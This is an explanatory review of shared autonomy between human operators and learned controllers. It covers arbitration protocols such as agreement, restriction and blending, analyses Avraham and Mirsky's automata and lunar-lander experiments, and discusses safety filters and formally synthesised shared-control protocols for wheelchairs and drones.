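# Shared Autonomy Between Human Operators and Learned Controllers

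## How a human operator and a learned controller share control

In shared autonomy, a person and an automatic controller act on the same machine, and a rule combines their inputs into one action. It lies between teleoperation, where a person drives a robot remotely, and full autonomy, where the robot acts alone. It is used in surgical robots, wheelchairs, drones and semi-autonomous cars. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 papers published in three robotics venues between 2020 and 2024, and found that assistive robots were the most common application (49 papers), just ahead of general manipulation (46). In a growing share of this work, engineers train the controller on data or let it learn by trial and error instead of programming its behaviour by hand.

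*Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024) gives the example of a car that can forbid its driver to change lanes. The driver is the operator and the car's software is the controller. The driver can choose "change" or "stay", and the software can choose "allow" or "restrict". The software restricts when another vehicle occupies the next lane. The car changes lanes only if the driver chooses "change" and the software chooses "allow"; otherwise it stays in its lane. Neither the driver nor the software can therefore make the car change lanes alone.

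Emergency lane-keeping systems in cars can resist the driver's steering, but the driver must be able to overrule them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) limits the force needed to override the steering correction to 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag.

Researchers call such arrangements "shared control" or "shared autonomy". The first term dates from the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where engineers wanted a computer to observe an operator's commands during work in space, infer the task and act accordingly. The second followed some twenty years later with ROTEX, a robot experiment of the German aerospace centre DLR. In an earlier survey, Selvaggio and other colleagues reserved "shared control" for systems whose level of autonomy the human sets by hand, and "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust it themselves. Hagenow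 and colleagues, including Selvaggio, now use the terms interchangeably because the methods overlap so much in practice.

Two recent papers describe "shared autonomy" and "shared control" in interchangeable terms. *SAPS* (2026), a paper on steering a pretrained robot policy, describes shared autonomy as how control and effort are distributed between a human operator and an autonomous system. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), which deals with vehicles, describes shared control as human and automation both contributing to a task and balancing authority between them.

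### States, actions and rewards

Most of the theory uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A *state* describes the situation, such as the car's lane and speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. An *action* is something the decision-maker can do in that state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, so a designer might add points for reaching the right exit and subtract many more for a collision. The learner tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that lead to more reward over time.

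A *Markov decision process* combines these pieces with a *transition function*, which gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. The process usually also includes a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A reward one step away keeps 99% of its value with a factor of 0.99, but only 20% with a factor of 0.2.

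All of this assumes one decision-maker. Avraham and Mirsky extend it to two by defining a shared system as

$$\langle S^{C} \times S^{E},\; A^{C} \times A^{E},\; T,\; R \rangle$$

where C stands for the controller and E for the operator, whom they call the black box. Each side has its own finite set of states (S) and its own finite set of actions (A). The transition function T takes both states and both actions and returns both next states. In their paper it is deterministic, though they note that one could add chance. The reward R scores the joint state, and designers can use it to ask for different things, such as reaching a goal, collecting as many points as possible, or keeping the two sides in step.

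The controller observes its own half of the state but not the operator's. Suppose two drivers drift towards the right-hand line at the same speed in the same traffic. One means to take the exit and the other has dozed off. To an observer who could see both halves, these would be different states and the process would be an ordinary Markov decision process. The controller can't tell them apart, yet the same response from it leads to different results, so its current observation is not enough to predict what comes next. Memory can help a little, since earlier behaviour sometimes reveals the operator's state. Avraham and Mirsky's controller therefore uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step.

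The *operation protocol*, the rule for combining the two actions, completes the definition of T. In the lane-change car the protocol is restriction: one side can let the other's action through or block it. Under an agreement protocol, a joint step succeeds only if the controller's action is one the operator's side can also take. Under blending, the machine executes a weighted combination of the two commands. Robotics papers more often use the term "arbitration". *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) treats the level of automation as emerging from both the arbitration scheme and the way the two parties interact, which seems right. For example, a cautious controller that can only block makes the car change lanes less often, while the same caution in a weighted average of steering angles makes it change lanes sluggishly.

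The formal definition is also wider than the older prose definition by Abbink and colleagues, which Avraham and Mirsky quote alongside it. In the older definition, shared control concerns tasks that either party could carry out alone under ideal circumstances. A controller whose only actions are allow and restrict fits the formal definition but not the older one, because it could not drive alone.

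### Proposal, evaluation, execution

When the driver asks for a lane change, the software evaluates the request, and the car then changes lanes or stays where it is, depending on the result. The transition function T combines both into one step. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) separates them and describes the interaction in three stages. First, one side proposes an action. The other then evaluates it, given the autonomy level (who holds how much authority) and the attention available for judging the proposal. Finally, the evaluation determines which action is executed, which may differ from the one proposed.

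Formally, an interpretation function takes the operator's and the controller's moves, together with the context, and either returns one of a finite set of outcomes or marks the combination as invalid. Each outcome has its own rule for what the machine executes. Shekhar and colleagues examine five outcomes, which include the familiar forms of shared autonomy.

| Outcome | Who puts the action forward | Who judges it | Who carries it out |
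|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Operator | Nobody | Operator |
| Advice | Controller | Operator | Operator, who follows the advice or does something else |
| Authorization | Controller | Operator | Controller if the operator accepts, operator if not |
| Full autonomy | Controller | Nobody | Controller |
| Recovery | Nobody: the interaction has broken down, for instance because attention is too low | Nobody | A fallback policy |

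Advice and authorization use the same acceptance rule and differ only in who carries out the manoeuvre once a proposal is accepted. This difference matters whenever the human or the controller is better at the manoeuvre than the other. The lane-change car fits the same scheme with the roles reversed, so the driver proposes a lane change and the software evaluates it. If the software rejects the proposal, the car always stays in its lane.

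Vehicle regulators make similar distinctions. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. A driver-initiated manoeuvre needs the driver's explicit command. For a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system must request confirmation and must not start without it, which is authorization in the sense of the table. A system-initiated manoeuvre requires only that the driver get enough notice to react. This is close to full autonomy, except that the driver can override the system at any time and remains responsible throughout. No manoeuvre may begin while the system is warning the driver about inattention, and if the driver never responds, the car brings itself to a stop, which is an example of recovery.

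The driver-confirmed case does not fit neatly into the three stages, because the driver and then the system evaluate the proposal. After the driver agrees, the system must check again that the target lane is free and that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. Shekhar and colleagues leave evaluation in several stages to future work.

Regulators disagree about how much a car may do without the driver's confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reported in January that a UN working party had endorsed letting the system start manoeuvres, such as overtaking, without the driver's explicit confirmation. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Norway's representative objected that this may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The working party still adopted the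 draft and sent it on for a vote in June 2026.

### What the navigation example shows

Shekhar and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a choice between three bridges. The first is safe and gives a reward of 15 immediately and, with probability 0.8, another 10 later. Crossing the second gives the operator a reward of −15 and the controller −40, followed by a reward of 150 with probability 0.99. The third gives the controller 20 immediately and the operator −15, followed by 112 with probability 0.9. The operator is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.2, and the controller is far-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.99.

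Left alone, the operator takes the first bridge, worth 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 16.6. The controller alone takes the third, worth about 120. Now let the controller advise the second. If the operator accepts, Shekhar and colleagues value the crossing at −15 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 150, or about 132. If the operator refuses, the value falls back to 16.6. Writing ρ for the probability of acceptance, advice is worth

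$$132\rho + 16.6(1-\rho)$$

and this exceeds the 120 of full autonomy only when ρ is above roughly 0.90. An attentive operator who accepts with probability 0.95 brings the value to 126. A distracted one, at 0.2, brings it down to 40.

The figure of 132 combines the operator's lower penalty for crossing with the controller's long horizon, as if accepting advice also gave the operator the controller's foresight. At the operator's own discount factor, the same crossing is worth 14.7, less than the safe bridge, and a controller crossing by itself would get 107. Advice beats full autonomy here because of how Shekhar and colleagues calculate its value, which they rightly call illustrative. The example still supports the more modest point that the value of advice depends on how likely the operator is to take it.

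They then build the bridges into an 8-by-9 grid, where each crossing leads into a corridor with no way back, and compute the best advice at four positions and five levels of attention. They simulate the operator with a formula rather than testing people. The simulated operator looks one step ahead and accepts a proposal with a probability that depends on attention and on how good the proposal looks. Advising does better than staying silent in all twenty combinations of position and attention. Just above the second bridge, the best advice is to go left, away from the bridge, at the three lower levels of attention and to cross at the two highest. The probability that the simulated operator accepts advice to cross rises from 0.47 at the lowest level to 0.86 at the highest. So a controller that can identify the right route may still do better to recommend another one if the operator is not paying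 attention.

However, attention does much more in this model than make people receptive. As attention goes from very low to very high, the value of the best policy at the start position rises from 1.9 to 7.3. Most of that gain would have come without any advice, since the value of saying nothing rises from 0.7 to 5.6.

An ordinary Markov decision process could describe all of this, as Shekhar and colleagues prove. Once the state includes the autonomy level and the attention level, the moves and the context determine the outcome, and the outcome determines the probabilities of what comes next, so earlier history no longer matters. They write that the distinction is "not one of expressiveness but of representation". Their representation lets a designer change how operators respond to advice by editing one rule instead of finding and changing entries throughout a transition table. In the worst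 case, every combination of moves and context needs its own outcome and the scheme saves nothing. Nobody has yet measured how much it saves in a realistic case.

I would worry more about another assumption, namely that the controller can observe the context.

 

UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement. A driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else would appear attentive.

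### Three outcomes that come apart

Task success, such as whether the lander lands or the car reaches its exit, is the obvious measure of any protocol, but it is easy to confuse with smooth cooperation. At every step of training and testing in a lunar-lander simulation, Avraham and Mirsky let the controller consult an adviser with full knowledge of the system. The share of steps counted as failures fell from 34.3% to zero, but the total reward barely changed, from 212.3 to 213.1.

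Some of the operator's decisions affect what the controller should do, but the controller does not observe them. For example, drivers may legally cross dashed lane markings, and current technology has particular difficulty telling whether a driver means to. The European Commission therefore limits the controller's power at dashed lines, requiring lane-keeping systems only to warn and not to steer, partly because it feared that annoyed drivers would switch the system off.

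A controller can also fail to learn a task when the operator hides nothing. One of Avraham and Mirsky's test systems, a small abstract machine that works like a combination lock, involves no hidden choice. Their learner still failed on 98% of steps when it trained alone, because it never found the right sequence. After the fully informed adviser had guided its training, it failed on 0.2%.

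## Requiring the operator and the controller to agree

A robot might hand instruments to a surgeon under an agreement protocol, in which a step succeeds only if the surgeon can use what the robot offers. Suppose the surgeon can now use a scalpel or a clamp, but not a needle. If the robot offers the clamp, the surgeon takes it and both go on to the next step. If the robot offers the needle, the surgeon does something else while the robot is still holding the needle.

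One advantage of requiring agreement is that neither the operator nor the controller can force the other into an action it cannot take. Blending, which takes a weighted average of their commands, does not guarantee this. If a driver steers left around an obstacle and the software steers right, the average may send the car straight into it.

The controller also learns from each refusal. In this case, it learns that the surgeon could not use a needle at that moment, even though it has no access to the surgeon's plan. This matters a good deal in Avraham and Mirsky's tests, where the controller has little other information.

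### The rule

Avraham and Mirsky describe each side as an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and walking through locks it again. An action is *enabled* in a state if it is available there, so walking through is enabled only when the turnstile is unlocked.

Formally, an automaton consists of a set of states S, an initial state ι, a set of actions A and a transition function δ. For each state s and action a, δ(s, a) is either the next state or the symbol ⊥, which means that no such move exists. The enabled actions in s are

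$$en(s) = \{a \in A \mid \delta(s,a) \neq \bot\}$$

and every state has at least one. With a(s) as shorthand for the state that action a leads to from s, the agreement protocol is

$$T(s^{C}, s^{E}, a^{C}, a^{E}) = \begin{cases} \big(a^{C}(s^{C}),\; a^{C}(s^{E})\big) & \text{if } a^{C} \in en(s^{E}) \\ \big(s^{C},\; a^{E}(s^{E})\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where C again stands for the controller and E for the operator. In the first case, the controller's action moves both sides. In the second, the controller stays in its current state and the operator's side moves on by its own action. A refusal therefore holds up only the controller.

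The first case counts as a success and the second as a failure. The *failure rate* is the share of steps that fail. In the automata, the only objective is for the two sides to agree, with no further task such as landing a craft.

### Enabled actions and equal actions

In their prose, Avraham and Mirsky say that the two sides proceed together if they have chosen the same action, $a^{C} = a^{E}$. The formula sets a weaker condition, because its first case requires only that the controller's action be enabled on the operator's side and does not include the operator's own choice.

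Suppose the surgeon can use either the scalpel or the clamp and would have picked the scalpel, but the robot offers the clamp. Under the formula, the step succeeds and the surgeon uses the clamp, whereas under the equal-actions rule, the step fails and the surgeon uses the scalpel. The two rules always give the same result when the operator has only one enabled action, because the operator must choose it, but they can differ when there are two or more.

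The difference affects how well a controller can do. If the surgeon tosses a fair coin to choose between two usable instruments, a robot that always offers a usable one never fails under the formula. Under the equal-actions rule it fails half the time, and learning cannot lower that rate.

The choice of rule also affects what a refusal or a success means. Under the formula, a refusal means that the action was impossible in the operator's current state, which is a fairly definite clue about that state. Under the equal-actions rule, the operator might have preferred something else. A success is more informative under the equal-actions rule, because it shows what the operator chose and not only what the operator could do.

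The formula guarantees less than the word "agreement" suggests. The controller cannot make the operator's side take an impossible action, but it can make it take a possible action that the operator did not choose. This hardly matters when the operator is an abstract machine, but a person with preferences would probably want the equal-actions rule, even though more steps would fail.

Because the automata are deterministic, the formula also implies that the controller's actions alone determine the states of both sides for as long as the operator's side accepts them. A controller that had learned how the operator's automaton works could then calculate the operator's state exactly without observing it. It can lose track only after a refusal, when the operator's side moves by an action that the controller does not see. A refusal gives the controller information about the operator's previous state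 but may leave it less certain about the current one.

### A learner that sees only acceptance and refusal

The learner in these tests comes from research on computer systems that must interact with an environment whose inner workings are unknown. In *Synthesizing Control for a System with Black Box Environment*, Iosti, Peled and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent neural network to minimize failed interactions. The network receives only a limited history of the controller's actions and whether the environment went along with them, not the environment's state.

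The controller needs memory because, under the second line of the formula, a refusal leaves it in the same state as before. A fixed policy that looked only at that state would offer the same action again, possibly forever. A recurrent network can take the refusal into account and try something else.

Iosti and colleagues also varied the loss function (the formula that scores the network's mistakes), the balance between exploration (trying new actions) and exploitation (repeating those that have worked), and the lookahead (how far into the future the training counts an action's consequences). Exploration and lookahead both matter for the automata below.

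Avraham and Mirsky chose this network because it requires few assumptions. It uses only states and actions, whereas other methods for shared control build in a model of the operator's goals or of a driver's steering movements. Its results are therefore a reasonable guide to how much a controller can gain from acceptance and refusal alone, though a learner with more built-in knowledge might do better.

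Researchers have long studied the related problem of reconstructing an automaton without seeing its internal structure. Cohen, Fogler and Peled contrast two established approaches. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm relies on asking whether the automaton accepts a given sequence of actions and whether a proposed reconstruction is correct. Another family of algorithms works from recorded sequences that it cannot choose.

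A controller under an agreement protocol is somewhere between the two. It chooses its own actions, so each step is like a small test of what the operator's side can do. But it can only test the present state, and it cannot undo a bad step within a run. When a test fails, the operator's side moves on without the controller seeing it. The controller also cannot check whether its overall model of the operator is right.

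### Three test automata

Avraham and Mirsky test the network on three small pairs of automata, each designed to pose a particular difficulty. The controller has three actions and, judging by the size of the network's input layer, between two and four states. Training took 40 rounds, and the runs grew from one step to 19. The table shows failure rates for the network without an adviser and for a controller that picks actions at random.

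| Test | What makes it difficult | Trained network | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | The operator's side takes a random branch that the controller does not see | 0.77% | 50.2% |
| Strategy | A step has to fail before later steps can succeed | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| Combination-lock | Only one sequence works, and a wrong step leads into a trap | 98.3% | 86.9% |

The tests were repeated with a different type of adviser, which gives a second set of results for the network alone and for random play, since the adviser plays no part in either. In this set, the network's failure rates were 0.80% on Cases, 48.8% on Strategy and 98.5% on Combination-lock, and those of random play were 50.2%, 49.9% and 86.7%. In both sets, the network was almost perfect on Cases, no better than random play on Strategy and worse than random play on Combination-lock.

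### Cases: one unseen branch

In Cases, the two sides reach a point where the controller's only action is *a*, which the operator's side cannot take, so the step must fail. By the second line of the formula, the operator's side then picks one of its own actions at random. Later, the controller must choose a path that matches the branch the operator took. That branch is hidden, and because it is random, the controller cannot use experience from earlier runs to predict it.

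Avraham and Mirsky write that this makes it hard to learn a policy with a success rate above 50%, yet their network succeeds on more than 99% of steps. They do not explain how both can be true, but some arithmetic suggests an answer.

Suppose there are two equally likely branches, and a run of n steps passes the fork once, at the beginning. The step at the fork fails for certain. The controller then guesses which branch the operator took, and is right half the time. If it guesses wrong, the operator's side refuses, and from this the controller can infer that the operator took the other branch. After that it has no reason to fail again. The expected number of failures is one forced failure plus half a failure from the guess, so the failure rate is

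$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n} = \frac{1.5}{n}$$

With n = 200 this is 0.75%, very close to the observed 0.77% and 0.80%.

A controller that cannot learn from the refusal might pick one branch and stick to it. In half of the runs it then fails once, and in the other half it fails on all 200 steps, assuming that the branch the operator took never accepts its action. That averages 100.5 failures per run, or 50.25%. A controller that tosses a coin at every step after the fork also averages 100.5 failures, and the observed figure for random play is 50.2%. On this reading, the remark about 50% is true of the guess itself and of any controller without memory. The network does better because a single refusal reveals the branch for the rest of the run.

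All of this assumes runs of 200 steps. Avraham and Mirsky give that length for their lunar-lander simulation but give no test length for the automata. Other values in the same set of results suggest it was also 200. Some configurations had failure rates of exactly 98.5%, 99.0% or 1.0% in every test, which in a run of 200 steps are 197, 198 and 2 failures. The shortest run lengths that could produce all three values, rounded to one decimal, are 194 to 206 steps.

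The spread of the results also fits, but only if each test averages many runs. A single run of 200 steps would end with one or two failures (0.5% or 1.0%), so single runs would vary by about 0.25 percentage points. The reported variation is only 0.04 points. If that is a standard deviation, each test must average roughly 40 runs. For random play, a single run of coin tosses would vary by about 3.5 points, and reducing that to the reported 0.46 would take nearly 60 runs. The setup description mentions only five training runs and five test runs per configuration.

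One result fits this interpretation less well. When the controller consulted a fully informed adviser at every step, it should have known the branch without guessing, leaving only the forced failure, a rate of 0.5%. The observed rate was 0.76%. Either the adviser did not reveal the branch, or the extra 0.26 percentage points have some other cause. The interpretation is still the simplest explanation of how a coin toss could lead to a failure rate below 1%, but it remains a reconstruction.

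If it is right, the failure rate is low largely because the run is long. The same controller would fail on 7.9% of steps in a run of 19 steps, the longest it saw in training, and on half of the steps in a run of three. An operator who made a new hidden choice every few steps would keep the failure rate high indefinitely. The result for Cases therefore shows that the network can recover from one hidden choice, but it provides little evidence of how the network would cope with a person who changes their mind.

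### Strategy: a failure worth having

When the operator and the controller act strategically, even after a first successful step, another step has to fail before they can work together for the rest of the run.

The formula implies that a failure can help. An accepted action moves both sides at once, and only a refusal lets the operator's side move while the controller stays where it is. If the two are out of step, one of them has to wait for the other. At the critical point in Strategy, the controller has an action that works immediately but causes trouble later, and the better choice is an action that the operator's side will refuse.

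How far ahead must the controller look to see this? Suppose that the tempting action succeeds and half of all later steps then fail, which is about how the trained network fares. The alternative fails once, and every later step succeeds. Over n steps, counting this one, the number of successes is

$$1 + \frac{n-1}{2} \;\text{ for the tempting action,} \qquad n - 1 \;\text{ for the alternative.}$$

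After three steps, both yield two successes. The alternative yields more only from the fourth step on, but after 200 steps it has 199 successes against 100.5. A learner that counts only the next step or two will therefore prefer the wrong action, however much experience it has.

The training runs lasted up to 19 steps, long enough for the benefit to show. But the network would have had to try the refused action and then connect it with successes several steps later, which is known as the credit assignment problem. It evidently didn't solve this problem, because its failure rate was only about one percentage point below that of random play in both sets of results, less than the variation between tests.

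The poor result does not mean the task is impossible. When Avraham and Mirsky let the controller follow the fully informed adviser throughout, it failed on 1.0% of steps, or two in a run of 200.

### Combination-lock: a trap that both sides accept

In Combination-lock, the controller has to find a particular sequence, which begins with *a*, *b*, *a*. The network did worse on this test than on the other two, even though it should be the easiest for a learner with enough time, because the operator hides nothing and whatever the controller learns in one run remains valid in the next.

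The difficulty arises at the second step, where the operator's side accepts two actions, one of which leads to a state from which the run cannot recover. Avraham and Mirsky explain this when discussing another version of their learner, which could consult the adviser when it was uncertain. Each of that version's five tests ended with a failure rate of either 0% or 98.5%, depending on which action it chose at that step. The network without an adviser evidently reached the same state. Its average failure rate of 98.3% is what four runs with 197 failures and one with 195 would produce, so in most runs it had three successful steps and then only failures.

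The training probably made the trap hard to detect. Training began with runs of one or two steps, in which both actions at the second step look equally good because the operator's side accepts both. The difference appears only in longer runs. By then the network may already favour the wrong action, and once it is in the trap, almost every action fails, so it gets very little information about which actions are better.

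Random play probably does better than the trained network mainly because the network chooses the same action every time. If that action is wrong, the network falls into the trap in every run. A random player chooses again in each run and is sometimes right. Its average of 86.9% would result if about 12% of runs avoided failure altogether and the rest went as badly as the network's. Three random guesses between two options are all correct in one case out of eight, or 12.5%, which would fit a three-step code that leaves the lock open once entered.

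If those odds are roughly right, the gap between 98.3% and 86.9% is weaker evidence against training than it looks. A network that settles on one arbitrary sequence repeats it in every run, so its runs amount to a single guess. Five such networks would all end up in the trap about half the time. The results show that training without an adviser did not help on this test, but it is harder to say whether it did harm.

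Combination-lock also helps to show which version of the agreement rule the experiments used. With the fully informed adviser at every step, the controller never failed. That would be almost impossible under the equal-actions rule if the operator's side chooses at random when it has two enabled actions, because it would choose the trap at the second step half the time, whatever the controller did. Under the formula, the controller's action decides where both sides go, so a controller that knows the code can always enter it. The experiments therefore appear to follow the formula rather than the prose.

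The trap is therefore an awkward result for the agreement protocol. The controller chose the fatal step and the operator's side accepted it, so it counted as a success by the measure in use. The protocol checks only whether the operator's side can take an action, not where the action leads. In Strategy the problem is reversed, because the controller does best to choose a step that the operator's side will refuse. Acceptance was a reliable guide only in Cases, where the controller needed to know only which branch the operator had taken.

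## Letting one side only block the other

An agreement protocol can't prevent a possible but fatal step, like the one into the combination-lock trap. Under a restriction protocol, one side judges the other's actions and can block them, but it cannot substitute its own.

Usually the operator acts and the controller blocks, as in a car that can refuse a lane change. Every action the machine takes is then one the operator requested. If the car changes lanes, both the driver and anyone investigating an accident know that the driver asked for it.

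The controller also needs very little information. To refuse a lane change, it must detect a vehicle in the next lane, but it doesn't need to predict where the driver is going. Many other shared-control systems work only if the controller has the goal or a list of possible goals. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) regard this requirement as a severe limitation in many settings.

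If the controller ignores the goal, engineers can specify safety separately from the task. For example, the same rule against entering an occupied lane applies to every destination.

How safe a block is depends largely on what the machine does next. A car that stays in its lane is usually safe for the moment, but a spacecraft falls if its engines are blocked.

### The lunar lander

Avraham and Mirsky test restriction on such a spacecraft, in a simulation called Lunar Lander from OpenAI's Gym library. At each step, the operator fires the left, right or central engine or does nothing. The controller is the craft's fuel system, which either injects fuel into the engines or doesn't. With C for the controller and E for the operator, as before, the protocol is

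$$T(s^{C}, s^{E}, a^{C}, a^{E}) = \begin{cases} \big(a^{C}(s^{C}),\; a^{E}(s^{E})\big) & \text{if } a^{C} = \text{inject} \\ \big(a^{C}(s^{C}),\; \text{nothing}(s^{E})\big) & \text{if } a^{C} = \text{do not inject} \end{cases}$$

An engine therefore fires only if the operator selects it and the controller supplies fuel. (The published formula has the letters for the two sides the wrong way round, but the accompanying text makes their roles clear.)

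Both sides have the same state, the lander's position, angle and velocities. Unlike in the automata, the controller can observe all of it, but it doesn't know how the operator will choose. It also seems to set the fuel without seeing which engine the operator has just picked, since both sides act at once in the formula.

Avraham and Mirsky trained the same recurrent network as before, in 40 rounds of 200 steps. Without an adviser, it reached an average total reward of 212.3, compared with −123.6 for a controller that injected fuel at random. Gym counts 200 points as solving the task, so 212.3 is a good result if they kept the usual scoring. The network's failure rate was 34.3%, compared with 50.5% for the random controller.

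In the automata, a step fails if the operator's side cannot take the controller's action. That definition makes no sense for the lander, where the operator chooses engines and the controller chooses whether to inject fuel. Avraham and Mirsky don't give another definition, so it is hard to say what counts as a failure there.

One possibility is that a step fails when the controller's choice differs from that of the fully informed adviser. A controller that chose by coin toss would then fail about half the time, and one that always followed the adviser would never fail, which matches their results. Another possibility is that a step fails whenever the controller withholds fuel. This fits the same figures only if the adviser never withheld fuel, in which case this operator would do best without a gate.

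A run with the fuel always on would help settle this, but Avraham and Mirsky don't report one. Without it, the 336-point gap between the trained and random controllers shows only that cutting off the engines at random ruins a landing, and that the network learned not to do so. The operator might have scored 212 points alone.

They don't say who or what the operator was, either. They report no human participants, so it was probably a program.

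### What a perfect gate leaves undone

Suppose each step calls for one particular engine, and the operator picks the right one 60% of the time. Suppose also that a perfect gate checks each choice and blocks only the wrong ones.

| | Right engine fires | Wrong engine fires | No engine fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Fuel on or off at random | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Perfect gate | 60% | 0% | 40% |

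The perfect gate removes every harmful firing, but the right engine still fires on only 60% of steps. The controller could raise that figure directly only if it could pick an engine itself.

How much the gate helps depends on how bad it is to do nothing. Let p be the probability that the operator is right, w the cost of firing the wrong engine, and d the cost of firing none when the craft needed one. The gate then improves the expected result of each step by

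$$(1-p)(w-d)$$

If a wrong firing loses one point (w = 1) and drifting loses none (d = 0), the gain is 0.4 points per step. But suppose the lander is falling fast and the operator fires a side engine instead of the central one. Blocking that firing won't slow the fall, so d is about as large as w and the gate gains almost nothing.

The gate's decision must also depend on the action the operator has chosen. If the gate has to turn the fuel on or off before the operator chooses, as the lander formula seems to imply, it can only allow both right and wrong firings or block both. If a right firing helps as much as a wrong one hurts, and the operator is right 60% of the time, such a gate can do no better than leave the fuel on.

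The 60% matters less when the operator has time to try again. If the attempts are independent and the gate blocks the wrong ones, the operator finds the right engine within three attempts with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Each retry adds delay, however, and an operator who has misunderstood the situation may keep choosing the same wrong engine no matter how often the gate blocks it.

### Safety-aware shared control

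Broad and colleagues tested a related method with people, also on a simulated lunar lander. Their controller first computes an action based only on safety. It looks ahead using a model of the lander learned from data, and it penalizes tilting, spinning, speed and closeness to obstacles. It has no information about the task and would hover if left alone.

The controller then compares its own command with the person's. Each command consists of two numbers, one for the main thruster and one for the side thrusters. With $u_h$ for the person's command and $u_a$ for the controller's, the lander executes

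$$u = \begin{cases} u_a & \text{if the lander is in an unsafe state} \\ u_h & \text{if it is safe and } \langle u_h, u_a \rangle \geq 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the product of the two main-thruster values plus the product of the two side-thruster values. It is negative when the commands point in broadly opposite directions.

For example, suppose the controller would choose (0.2, 0.6) and the person chooses (0.8, −0.5). The inner product is 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14, so the controller blocks the command and both thrusters stay off. If the person had chosen (0.8, −0.1), the inner product would be 0.10, and the lander would execute the whole command, including the small push in the wrong direction.

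Under the first line of the rule, the controller replaces the person's command with its own instead of only blocking it. This line applies when the lander comes within a certain distance of an obstacle. By then, switching off the thrusters may not prevent a crash.

Twenty people flew the lander with a game controller in three settings: open space, a space with moving obstacles, and a narrow passage between two fixed ones. Each person made ten attempts per setting with the filter and ten without, for a total of 1,200. An attempt succeeded if the lander crossed a line without crashing. With the filter, 96.0% of attempts succeeded, compared with 38.5% without it.

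This is a very large improvement, but the task suited the method. Participants only had to get across the line, by any route they liked, so once the software prevented crashes, they had few other ways to fail. Landing on a small pad would have been a harder test. Broad and colleagues don't report how often the controller accepted, blocked or replaced a command, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from blocking alone.

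The filter also changed how people flew. In open space, successful attempts averaged 27.0 seconds with the filter and 15.5 without it. With the filter, the lander crossed the line almost upright and at about a third of the speed it had without the filter, when it was often badly tilted. Some of the extra time probably comes from the penalty on speed, and some may have been spent waiting for a command that the controller would accept. A safety rule can therefore impose a style of flying even when it leaves the goal open.

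Half of the participants flew with the filter first. When they later flew without it, they succeeded in 46% of attempts, compared with 34% for those who had started without it. The difference was statistically significant only in the narrow passage, where the success rates were 18% and 0%. Broad and colleagues conclude that people can learn safely with the filter and keep the skill afterwards. But the participants who started with the filter had also had more practice by the time they flew without it. Separating the effect of the filter from that of practice would have required another group that practised for just as long without the filter.

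Broad and colleagues then trained a small neural network to imitate the successful demonstrations. Such networks tend to drift into situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where their mistakes get worse, a problem known as covariate shift. Running the network's commands through the same filter keeps it closer to familiar situations. The network could not avoid the obstacles in the narrow passage without the filter. It avoided the obstacles in all the filtered flights they show, but they selected successful flights and give no success rates.

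The network still needed the filter, which is not surprising. The filter had kept people out of trouble during the demonstrations, so the network had little opportunity to learn to avoid it by itself.

The imitation part of this 2019 work now looks dated. Researchers have since moved on to diffusion policies, networks that generate movements by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. A wearable robotic hand from 2026, described below, uses one to grasp tools. The other weak point is the distance at which the controller takes over. Broad and colleagues chose it by experiment, and there is no proof that it is large enough. A separate line of research, which began a few years before theirs, tries to provide such proofs.

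### Computing a rule with a guarantee

Formal methods are techniques for proving that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. *Synthesis* computes a controller that meets such a requirement, if one exists.

In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016) applied synthesis to a wheelchair that has to cross a room without hitting a robot vacuum cleaner. They modeled the room as a Markov decision process with 2,304 states and asked five people to steer through a simulation of it. From each person's commands they estimated a *human strategy*, the probability of each command in each state. They then computed a strategy for the controller so that a blend of the two would reach the exit safely with probability at least 0.7, while changing the human strategy as little as possible.

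For one participant, the human strategy alone succeeded with probability 0.546 and the blend with probability 0.747. If the person has a weight of 0.1 in some state, the wheelchair in effect follows their command there one time in ten and the controller's the rest of the time, so blending is not a restriction protocol.

A small example by Jansen and colleagues shows that the operator's mistakes can limit this kind of protocol too. An operator chooses between a riskier and a safer action at two points, and picks the riskier one half the time. This leads to a bad outcome with probability 0.25, but the requirement allows only 0.21. To meet it, the blend must choose the riskier action no more than about 29% of the time. If the designer gives the operator a weight above 0.582, no controller can meet the requirement, even one that never chooses the riskier action.

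Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, found a way to compute the smallest sufficient change to any chosen precision. In a room of the same size, the largest change to the probability of any command was 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the earlier method. Stricter requirements led to much larger changes. In a drone-surveillance task, the largest change rose from 0.05 to 0.60 when the required probability of success rose from 0.7 to 0.9 and the average time allowed to reach the next region fell from 80 time steps to 20.

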